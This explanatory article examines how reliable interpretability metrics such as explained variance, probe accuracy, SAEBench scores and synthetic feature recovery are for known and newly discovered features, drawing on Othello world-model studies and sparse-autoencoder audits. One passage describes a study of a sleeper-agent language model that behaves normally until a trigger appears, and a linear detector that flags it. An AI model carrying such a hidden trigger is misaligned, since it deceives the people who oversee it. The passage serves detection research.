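# How reliable interpretability metrics are for known and for newly discovered features of neural networks

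## Features, metrics and what makes a feature known

Interpretability research tries to work out what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a large calculation whose parameters are learned from examples, and nobody decides beforehand what its intermediate values should represent. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. A feature might correspond to text in French, the first letter of a word, or the state of one square on a game board.

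Automated searches return thousands and sometimes millions of candidate features, too many for people to examine one at a time, so researchers sort them with numerical scores. The natural way to check a score is to test it on a feature for which the correct answer is available from another source. However, researchers mostly need scores for newly discovered features, which have no independent answer to check against. A score's success on known features is evidence that it works on new ones only if the two kinds of feature are similar in the ways that affect the score.

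### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a network processes an input by producing a list of numbers, its *activations*. Transformers, the design behind current language models, read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They carry one list of numbers per token through all their layers, and each layer adds its output to that list. A list with $d$ entries can be treated as a vector $h$, a point in $d$-dimensional space.

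The obvious guess is that each entry, or neuron, stands for one concept. Often it doesn't. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this pushed the field from single neurons towards *directions*, fixed combinations of many neurons. On this picture

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present in the current input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, among them concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces in activation space. Their definition of a feature also has a causal half. The activation of the structure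 must predict the concept, and it must matter for what the network does about that concept. A direction that merely predicts would not qualify.

The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, using directions that cannot all be at right angles to one another. This would explain why single neurons often seem polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, since each neuron takes part in many directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models because, as Barez and colleagues point out, polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

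### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, finding features means recovering a long list of directions from a short list of numbers. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In its basic form it computes

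$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $z$ is a list much longer than $h$, and $\hat h$ is the attempted reconstruction. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and each latent has its own direction in $W_{\text{out}}$, the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus a charge for using latents. The charge (the L1 penalty) keeps most latents at zero on any given token. A latent is a candidate for a feature. Nothing in the formula guarantees that it is one.

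In a made-up example with two activations, three features have directions 120 degrees apart: $A=(1,\,0)$, $B=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. Suppose an input contains only $A$, with strength 2, so that $h=(2,0)$. An encoder that uses the same three directions takes the dot product of $h$ with each and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code $(2,0,0)$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ exactly. Two activations can therefore represent three features without loss, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

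Now let $A$ and $B$ occur together, each with strength 1. Then $h=(0.5,\,0.87)$, the encoder returns $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. A fourth dictionary entry in the direction $(0.5,\,0.87)$ would reconstruct the vector perfectly with one latent at strength 1. The sparsity penalty would then be 1, whereas correctly representing $A$ and $B$ as separate latents at full strength would give a penalty of 2. If the pair is common enough, training can therefore produce an "$A$-and-$B$" latent, which improves reconstruction and reduces the number of active latents but matches none of the three original features.

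### What the main metrics measure

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by two quantities together. One is *explained variance*,

$$EV = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens and $\bar h$ is the average activation. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than giving the average every time. The other is sparsity, usually written $L_0$: the average number of latents that are not zero on a token. The two pull against each other, because a dictionary that may use more entries will reconstruct better, and a figure for one means little without the other. Together they support a claim about the dictionary as a whole, namely that it can rebuild these vectors from a few entries at a time. As the example above shows, they do not vouch for any single entry.

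A variant asks whether the reconstruction is good enough for the rest of the network. Researchers put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, let the network finish its calculation, and measure its prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ (lower is better):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}} ,$$

where "ablated" means that they wipe the activations out, for instance by setting them to zero. With an original loss of 3.0, an ablated loss of 8.0 and a loss of 3.5 after reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 90%. This is closer to what people care about, since it weights errors by their consequences. But an autoencoder may reproduce the activations by a different route from the one the network takes, and Barez and colleagues list the confusion of the two among the field's classic pitfalls. The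 measures also sit close to the training objective. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, write that they have no gold-standard way to assess a dictionary and have found the training loss itself to be a useful proxy.

*Probe accuracy* measures how well a concept that people have chosen can be read from a network's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to do this. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, which turns weighted sums of the activations $h$ into a probability for each answer. High accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it, and a powerful enough probe may have computed the answer itself. To guard against this, researchers can use a control task, in which they assign labels at random and subtract the probe's accuracy on those labels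 from its accuracy on the real ones. They can also probe an untrained network for comparison. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, or that the probe is too simple to read it in the form the network encodes it.

An *explanation score* tests a written description of a latent. A language model uses the description to predict where the latent will fire, and the score measures how well the predictions match where it actually fires. A high score is evidence that the description is accurate, but a latent with an excellent description can still have no effect on the network's output.

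For that, researchers need an *intervention*: they change an activation deliberately and watch the output. If $M$ is the network's performance on some behaviour, then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{component removed})}{M(\text{intact})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(\text{only the component left working})}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

If removing a feature lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, its necessity score is 0.75. Of the usual measures, only interventions like this directly test whether the network uses a feature, but they can mislead. When removal changes nothing, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. When adding a direction changes the output as hoped, it may do so through a path the network does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every removal with the removal of random components of the same size, which at least separates general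 damage from damage to the behaviour being studied.

### Planted, labelled and traced features

A feature is *known* when the correct answer about it is available without relying on the metric being tested. Researchers can get this answer in three ways, which provide different guarantees.

Researchers can plant a feature, either by generating artificial data from a list of features they wrote themselves or by training a network to have a particular flaw. They then know what they put in, but they may not know how the network stores it, and planted features may be unusually easy to find. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They built a linear detector from generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated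 triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (the AUROC is the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an ordinary one). They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. The result shows that the detector can find this particular backdoor, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector would find a subtler one.

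People can also label the concept in the inputs, for example by marking which words are nouns or which board squares hold a white disc. Most probing work relies on such labels because they are easy to collect in large numbers. They establish that the concept is present in the data, but not whether the network uses the same categories.

The most laborious route is to trace the mechanism, using interventions to follow a calculation through the network until its steps are clear. This gives evidence about what the network does with the feature, so it provides the best answer key of the three where it is possible, though still a provisional one. Barez and colleagues estimate that a traced circuit (the set of components that carries out the calculation) typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and they describe a case in which the explanation was revised twice. Chughtai and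 colleagues (2023) used representation theory to explain how small networks learn group operations, which are algebraic generalisations of addition. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a framework that incorporated them.

A *newly discovered* feature has none of this support. A search produces a latent, and its description usually comes from the inputs on which the latent fires most strongly, so the description is not independent of the latent. The feature may also have no natural human description. Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for concepts that lack one but are coherent and reusable inside a network.

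### A known concept, wrongly specified

Work on the board game Othello clearly shows the difference between having a label and having the right label. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, in order, without the board or the rules. After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memory of past games could not explain this, since a network trained without any game that opened on one of the four possible first squares still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

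Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These labels were sensible, and a short program can compute them from the moves. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% for the same probes on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added very little. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

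Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in Li and colleagues | Accuracy in Nanda and colleagues |
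|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black / white / empty | 76.9–79.6% | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black / white / empty | 88.7–98.3% | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine / yours / empty | not tested | 90.9–99.6% |
| Linear, untrained network | baseline | 71.1–73.3% | 33.9–37.0% |

(The ranges run from the worst layer to the best, with the error rates of the earlier study converted to accuracies.)

The labels mattered so much because a linear probe can add but cannot multiply. Let $s=+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $p=+1$ on odd moves and $-1$ on even moves. Black is mine on odd moves and white is mine on even moves, so a disc is black exactly when $s\times p=+1$. A linear probe with perfect access to both $s$ and $p$ could therefore still be unable to determine the colour. It can, however, recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total in the data of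 Li and colleagues. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of the rest would score roughly 76%, close to the scores of the linear colour probes in both studies. The nonlinear probe succeeded because its extra layer could do the multiplication, so part of the "nonlinear representation" was in the probe.

The two untrained baselines in the table differ by more than 30 points. The lower one is easy to beat, since it falls below the 53% one gets by always answering "empty". A linear colour probe on the trained network shows almost no improvement over the higher one. The same probe result can therefore look like a moderate success or a near-total failure, depending on the baseline.

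Interventions did not reveal the mislabelling either. Both teams altered the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether its predicted moves became the legal moves of the altered position, counting wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves as errors. With no intervention, the average was 2.72 errors per position. Editing through the nonlinear colour probe reduced it to 0.12, and adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector reduced it to 0.10. Both results show that the network uses board information to choose its moves, but nobody had reason to suspect from an error count of 0.12 that a simpler description existed.

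Later work showed that networks with similar probe scores can differ in whether they use the probed feature. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which covers smaller Othello networks, linear probes read the board from the first layer about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers. Interventions showed that the one-layer networks did not use the board read by the probe to choose moves, while a network with four layers and one attention head per layer did, like the full-sized network. The board feature does not seem to be specific to one training run. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with strong similarity between their board features.

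Even with the right labels, the account had gaps. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board first and then the legal moves. From about mid-game, it often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the board, and they suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares remain empty. They also found an unexpected feature, a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Probes read it well, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of up to 97. Subtracting it cut the errors on a related test from 1.69 to 0.49, a real effect but a less complete one than for "mine" and "yours", where the figure was 0.10.

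Nanda and colleagues describe the black-and-white labels as a case of "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. Their measurements broadly agree with the earlier team's, and the mistake was in the choice of labels for the probe. Somebody eventually thought of better labels, and it helped that there are only so many ways to describe an Othello board. There is no obvious limit to the descriptions worth trying for a latent from a language model.

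### When a single number can decide

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay by the Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn, makes a similar argument for why people in their field should be slow to trust their own metrics. A summary statistic reduces a large amount of data to one number and discards most of the information. Olah and Jermyn argue that mature sciences can rely on such statistics because they have few serious rival hypotheses. For example, physicists can use a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against one specific alternative, with a statistic that should differ between the two. In a young field, researchers may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet. A physicist in the 1800s who ranked explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, however careful the ranking.

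The Othello result fits this account fairly well. Once "mine and yours" could be compared with "black and white", probe accuracy clearly showed which description fit the model better. Before that, the 75% accuracy was measured correctly but supported the wrong conclusion.

They sharply criticise papers, including their own, that define a metric, claim that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it rigorously, with error bars, when the weak point is whether the metric tracks the property at all. Their example is Anthropic's attempt to fix *shrinkage*, a known defect of sparse autoencoders. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to a latent's strength, so training pushes strengths below their true values. For a single latent with true strength 2, minimising $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=2-\lambda/2$, which for $\lambda=0.4$ is 1.8. The team replaced the penalty with one proportional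 to the $\tanh$ of the strength, which rises at first and then levels off. The new penalty still pushes a latent on the edge of firing towards zero as before, but has almost no effect on one that fires strongly.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that new autoencoders beat the old ones on the combination of $L_0$ and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but that their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers attributed this to a large number of latents that fired very often, some of them on more than 10% of tokens. They tried a wide range of settings but could not fix the problem, and they set the idea aside.

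The inspection showed that the dictionary was less useful to its readers, which was reason enough to drop it, but not that it was less faithful to the network. How hard a latent is to interpret depends partly on the people reading it, and a latent that nobody can describe might still correspond to something the network uses. The verdict on $\tanh$ was also not final. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a $\tanh$ penalty again, this time together with latents that stay at zero until they pass a learned threshold. The team says that it has not tested all the choices in that recipe separately, so it is unclear what made the difference. The earlier result still matters for the reliability of metrics, because two standard scores improved markedly while interpretability, the quality the researchers were after, got worse, and they found this out only by inspecting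 the dictionary.

Qualitative work can also mislead, and Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with it. They suggest trusting observations whose structure is too rich to be noise or an artefact of the method, as in the first drawings of cells under a microscope. They also give saliency maps as a warning. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, and they can look strikingly structured even though much of the structure comes from the original photograph. Describing an Othello board by its black and white discs is a similar case, because that description seems natural to a person looking at the board.

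### Why a calibrated metric can fail on discoveries

Suppose that somebody has nonetheless done the work and calibrated a metric on known features. The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Of the candidates that are real features, 90% pass the test. Of those that are not, 10% pass. How far one should believe a pass depends on a third number, the share of candidates that were real to begin with:

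$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\,r}{0.9\,r+0.1\,(1-r)} ,$$

where $r$ is that share. Take 1,000 candidates from a setting that researchers understand well, where 800 are real. Then 720 real ones pass and so do 20 false ones, and a pass is right about 97% of the time. Now take 1,000 from an open-ended search in which only 50 are real. Of these 45 pass, along with 95 of the 950 false ones, and a pass is right about 32% of the time. The metric has not changed in any respect. To get back to 97% in the second setting, its false-pass rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.13%.

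Nobody knows the value of $r$ for a real dictionary, because measuring it would require the missing ground truth. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If two such tests have the same error rates, a candidate that passes both is real about 81% of the time even when $r$ is 5%. This independence is hard to achieve with interpretability scores, though, because several of them use the same activations and often the same autoencoder.

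The calculation assumed that the 90% and 10% pass rates carry over from known features to new ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Rare features barely affect explained variance. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 contributes roughly a thousandth as much variance as an equally strong one that fires on one token in ten, so a dictionary can leave it out and score almost as well. In tests on synthetic data, autoencoders have also recovered mainly the frequent features. Complex features can be missed too, as when the linear probes in Othello failed on a property that was the product of two others. Yet researchers tend to calibrate on features that people could name and label in bulk, which favours common and simple ones. Suppose that real but rare features pass only 40% of the time, while 5% of candidates are still real and 10% of false ones still pass. A pass is then right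 about 17% of the time, and among 1,000 candidates, 30 of the 50 real features fail the test.

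## Synthetic data in which every feature is known

Researchers can avoid the bias towards common and simple features by creating the features themselves. They choose a direction for each feature, combine the directions into artificial activations, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. Because they decide how often each feature occurs, they can include as many rare features as they like and check which ones the autoencoder found.

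### How researchers build and score synthetic activations

The recipe takes the superposition hypothesis literally. Researchers pick $M$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_M$ of length 1 in a space with fewer than $M$ dimensions, and compute each artificial activation as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{M} b_i\,c_i\,d_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present in the example and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is its strength. Nearly all the $b_i$ are 0 in any one example. The autoencoder receives only $x$. After training, researchers compare its dictionary with the directions they planted.

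The simplest comparison takes each feature and finds the latent whose direction lies closest to it:

$$\text{recovery}(d_i)=\max_j\ \cos(d_i,w_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the decoder. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Some similarity arises by chance. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.35 on average, so researchers set the bar for recovery much higher, for example at 0.8 or 0.9.

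This score lets one latent count for several features. One-to-one matching prevents this. An algorithm pairs each latent with at most one feature, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. The average similarity of the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

Both scores depend only on directions, but researchers can also check whether a latent fires on the right examples. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 examples, and its latent fires on all 100 and on 300 others. The latent misses no examples of the feature, but only a quarter of its firings are correct, so its F1 score is 0.4 even if its direction is perfect.

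### Similar reconstruction, very different recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently of the others, and an average example contained about 20 of them. They matched the autoencoders' settings to the data, with 3,200 latents in each dictionary and a target of 20 active latents per example.

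The four designs compared differ mainly in how they limit the active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on every input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each one has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

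In the first version of the experiment, every feature fired on 0.625% of examples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit, which makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions.

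In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 examples to 3 in a million, which is closer to the long tail seen in practice. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Dictionaries with the same explained variance therefore differed about fivefold in how many features they found.

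### Why frequent features come first

The range of frequencies in the second version explains much of the result. By a rough calculation from that range, the most frequent 23% of features produce about 90% of all firings, and the rarest half produce less than 1%. Firing strengths follow the same distribution for every feature, so an autoencoder could leave out the rarest half (1,600 features) and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

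Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ fires, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most frequent. A dictionary with $m$ latents has to leave most of that tail unrepresented, and $T(m)$ measures the error this causes. Under the theorem's conditions, the dictionary recovers every feature for which

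$$p_i \ \ge\ C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The idea is that leaving out such a feature would cost more than the whole unavoidable error, so a dictionary with nearly the best possible reconstruction cannot afford it. The guarantee is modest. If the frequencies fall off as the inverse square of the rank, the guaranteed number of features grows with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary needs four times as many latents to double it. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recover many more features than the theorem promises.

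A dictionary with as many latents as there are features has no tail, so $T(m)=0$. The theorem implies that such a dictionary should recover every feature if its error is within a constant factor of the best possible and sparse combinations of the planted directions stay well separated. Three of the four designs did not recover every feature, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the best possible error here is zero and an explained variance of 0.7 is far from that. The required separation is also harder to achieve in a crowded space.

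The encoder may be part of the problem. It uses dot products between the input and a set of directions to determine which features are present. A planted feature that is present contributes about 1 to its own dot product, but in 100 dimensions the other active features add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Dozens of the 3,180 absent features will therefore have dot products above 1. Even an encoder that used the true directions would often pick the wrong latents, and a different dictionary might work better with it. Interference cannot be the whole explanation, since TopK computes the same kind of dot products and recovered nearly every feature when the frequencies were equal. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that an explained variance of 0.7 is compatible with almost any rate of recovery. It provides much less evidence about an explained variance close to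 1 at the correct sparsity.

### Testing the benchmarks against a known dictionary

A score that cannot show that a dictionary is good might still rank several dictionaries in the right order, which is enough for choosing between designs. SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for this purpose. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

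For ground truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model he developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. He describes the main version as having 16,384 features with random directions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 family trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, which imitates how a text about jazz is also about music. Siblings never fire together. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Firing frequencies fall steeply from the first feature in the list to the last.

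He trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for a quarter of the features, and he assumed that the autoencoders would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. He used the other 12,288 as a negative control, since test results on features that a dictionary does not represent should not correlate with the dictionary's quality. He also built an "oracle" by hand, with exactly the right latent directions and activations for the first 4,096 features.

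He could make synthetic versions of three kinds of benchmark:

- *Sparse probing* picks the $k$ latents that are most informative about a concept and trains a probe on those alone. There were 92 tasks, such as deciding whether feature 1,347 is firing. Some tasks used combinations of two or three features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter.
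- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of four related classes, for example four professions, and removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the other three. If the first loses 30 points of accuracy and the others lose 5, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic version the classes were four sibling features.
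- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts from a probe with a deliberate flaw. If every doctor in the training data is a man, a probe for doctors may rely on gender. The test removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced data.

Chanin ranked the 35 autoencoders by each benchmark and compared that ranking with their rankings by MCC and by agreement in firing (F1). A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

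| Benchmark | Features tested | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | single, within reach | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing | combinations, within reach | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing | single, out of reach | 16 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP | within reach | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | within reach | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP | out of reach | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
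| SCR | within reach | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | within reach | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(The TPP row with 500 latents rests on 15 of the 35 autoencoders.)

Sparse probing did best. It tracked MCC closely for combinations of features and only weakly for single features out of reach, as it should. But its scores saturated on single features within reach, where almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99% while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probing score near the maximum is therefore compatible with a wide range of dictionaries.

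At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP was unrelated to MCC for the features it should measure, and somewhat related to it for the control features. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with MCC at the same setting, but the oracle, which is a perfect dictionary, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 latents, SCR's correlation with MCC was negative (−0.31), so better dictionaries tended to score worse. One possible reason is that SCR removes more latents than the unwanted concept occupies. In the oracle, the concept takes up one or two latents, so removing ten also removes eight or nine that represent something else.

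The table also shows that the result depends on which ground-truth score is used. Probing for single features agrees moderately with MCC and slightly disagrees with F1. A probe sets its own threshold, so it doesn't penalise a latent that fires too often, whereas F1 does. Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it follows either MCC or F1.

With family trees, the planted directions are not even the only correct ones. Peng and colleagues use an identity that makes this clear. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the strengths of a parent and its child, with directions $a_p$ and $a_c$. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

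$$z_p a_p+z_c a_c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c-\lambda a_p).$$

The parent is always present when the child is, so the two latents on the right fire on the same inputs as the two on the left and give the same sum. If the original directions are at right angles and $\lambda=1$, the new child direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the planted one. A dictionary that used this direction would reconstruct the data perfectly and its latents would fire on the right inputs, but the child latent would fall below a cosine threshold of 0.8. Such alternatives could account for part of the shortfall in MCC on tree-structured data, though nobody has measured how much.

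Explained variance was more useful for ranking the designs than for certifying that a design had recovered the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, averaged over the features.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Average recovery | Explained variance, 100 active latents | Average recovery |
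|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

With 20 active latents, the two measures rank the designs in the same order. With 100, the rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied. Comparisons across sparsity levels are less reliable, since BatchTopK with 100 active latents explains about as much variance as TopK with 20 but recovers the known features clearly less well.

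### Repeating the benchmarks on a real model

Two of the six metrics, the explanation score and RAVEL, have no synthetic version. The explanation score needs readable text to describe, and artificial vectors don't come from text. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. This requires a language model to intervene on, and artificial vectors don't feed into one. Chanin therefore could not check these two metrics against planted features, although they are the closest to the questions people ask about a new latent (what it means and what it does).

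He could still test on a real model whether the scores were repeatable. He took a published autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and ran each benchmark five times with different random seeds. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any variation came from the benchmark. A variant of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was among the most repeatable. With five latents, its accuracy averaged 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002. From five runs, the smallest reliable difference between two single scores is about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.008 in this case. For TPP with 10 latents, the average was 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.010, so the scores of two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.039 for the difference to be reliable, more than the average score itself.

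The explanation score and RAVEL's main score were also steady, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.001. But a steady score can still fail to reflect a broken decoder. On a smaller Gemma autoencoder, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy went only from 0.858 to 0.857, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR dropped to nearly zero. Probing accuracy followed MCC on synthetic data presumably because encoders and decoders usually improve together, but it does not reveal when an autoencoder has a good encoder and a poor decoder.

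Chanin also trained four new autoencoders on Gemma for 1.5 billion tokens each and measured them at intervals. Reconstruction and most other scores improved steadily, but TPP with 50 or more latents declined for all four, and SCR with its standard 10 latents declined for two. He takes this as a sign that the metrics are broken. That inference assumes that training improves a dictionary in the ways these metrics are meant to measure, although the training objective only targets reconstruction and sparsity. A dictionary can improve on both and become harder to interpret, as happened with the $\tanh$ penalty that Anthropic discarded. The synthetic results also suggest that these two metrics are unreliable, which makes Chanin's reading more convincing than the curves alone would.

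The hardest test was to tell similar autoencoders apart, which is what people developing new designs usually need to do. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably detected differences between the variants. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as explained variance and the share of latents that ever fire. The others were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. On nine scores, a different variant came first for each seed, although that number alone could easily arise by chance. Explained variance ranked the four variants in the same order every time. It is among the most repeatable measures, even though the synthetic data shows that it can be high when most features are missing.

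### A matching direction that never fires

A score that stays the same when the decoder is shuffled does not detect errors in direction. Conversely, a latent can have the right direction but not fire for the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The training objective gave some features more weight than others, and the network represented the 22 most important and dropped the other ten.

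Bal trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 128 latents, on the 8-dimensional activations. One used 4 active latents and matched all 22 features well, while the other used 13 and was deliberately poor. For each feature, he found the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. He then presented the feature alone, set that latent to zero, and checked whether the network's output for the feature fell.

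In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the poor autoencoder never fired for their feature, so removing them changed nothing. The abstract overstates this result as up to 77% of features that pass a standard bar of 0.90, when only one of the 17 had reached that bar, according to the body of the paper. In a rerun under stricter numerical controls, all 22 features in the good autoencoder passed the bar, and 2 of their latents never fired. In the poor autoencoder, 18 features passed, and 3 of their latents never fired.

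The two failures in the good autoencoder had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have caught them. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, a standard arrangement in superposition. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The score ignored the sign of the cosine, so the same latent was the best match for both. That latent fired on every example of feature 1 but on none of feature 8, because an encoder with a ReLU passes only positive values.

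It is doubtful that this counts as a failure of the autoencoder. The nearest-latent score that Korznikov and colleagues use keeps the sign, so it would have given this latent about −1 for feature 8 and matched the feature to a different latent. One-to-one matching would have counted the latent only once. Bal examined only the best unsigned match for each feature, so another latent that points the right way may well carry feature 8. The failure lies mainly in the scoring method, although Bal describes that method as conventional.

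When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. A researcher could therefore use the latent's direction to steer the network towards feature 8, but couldn't use the latent's activity to monitor when the feature is present.

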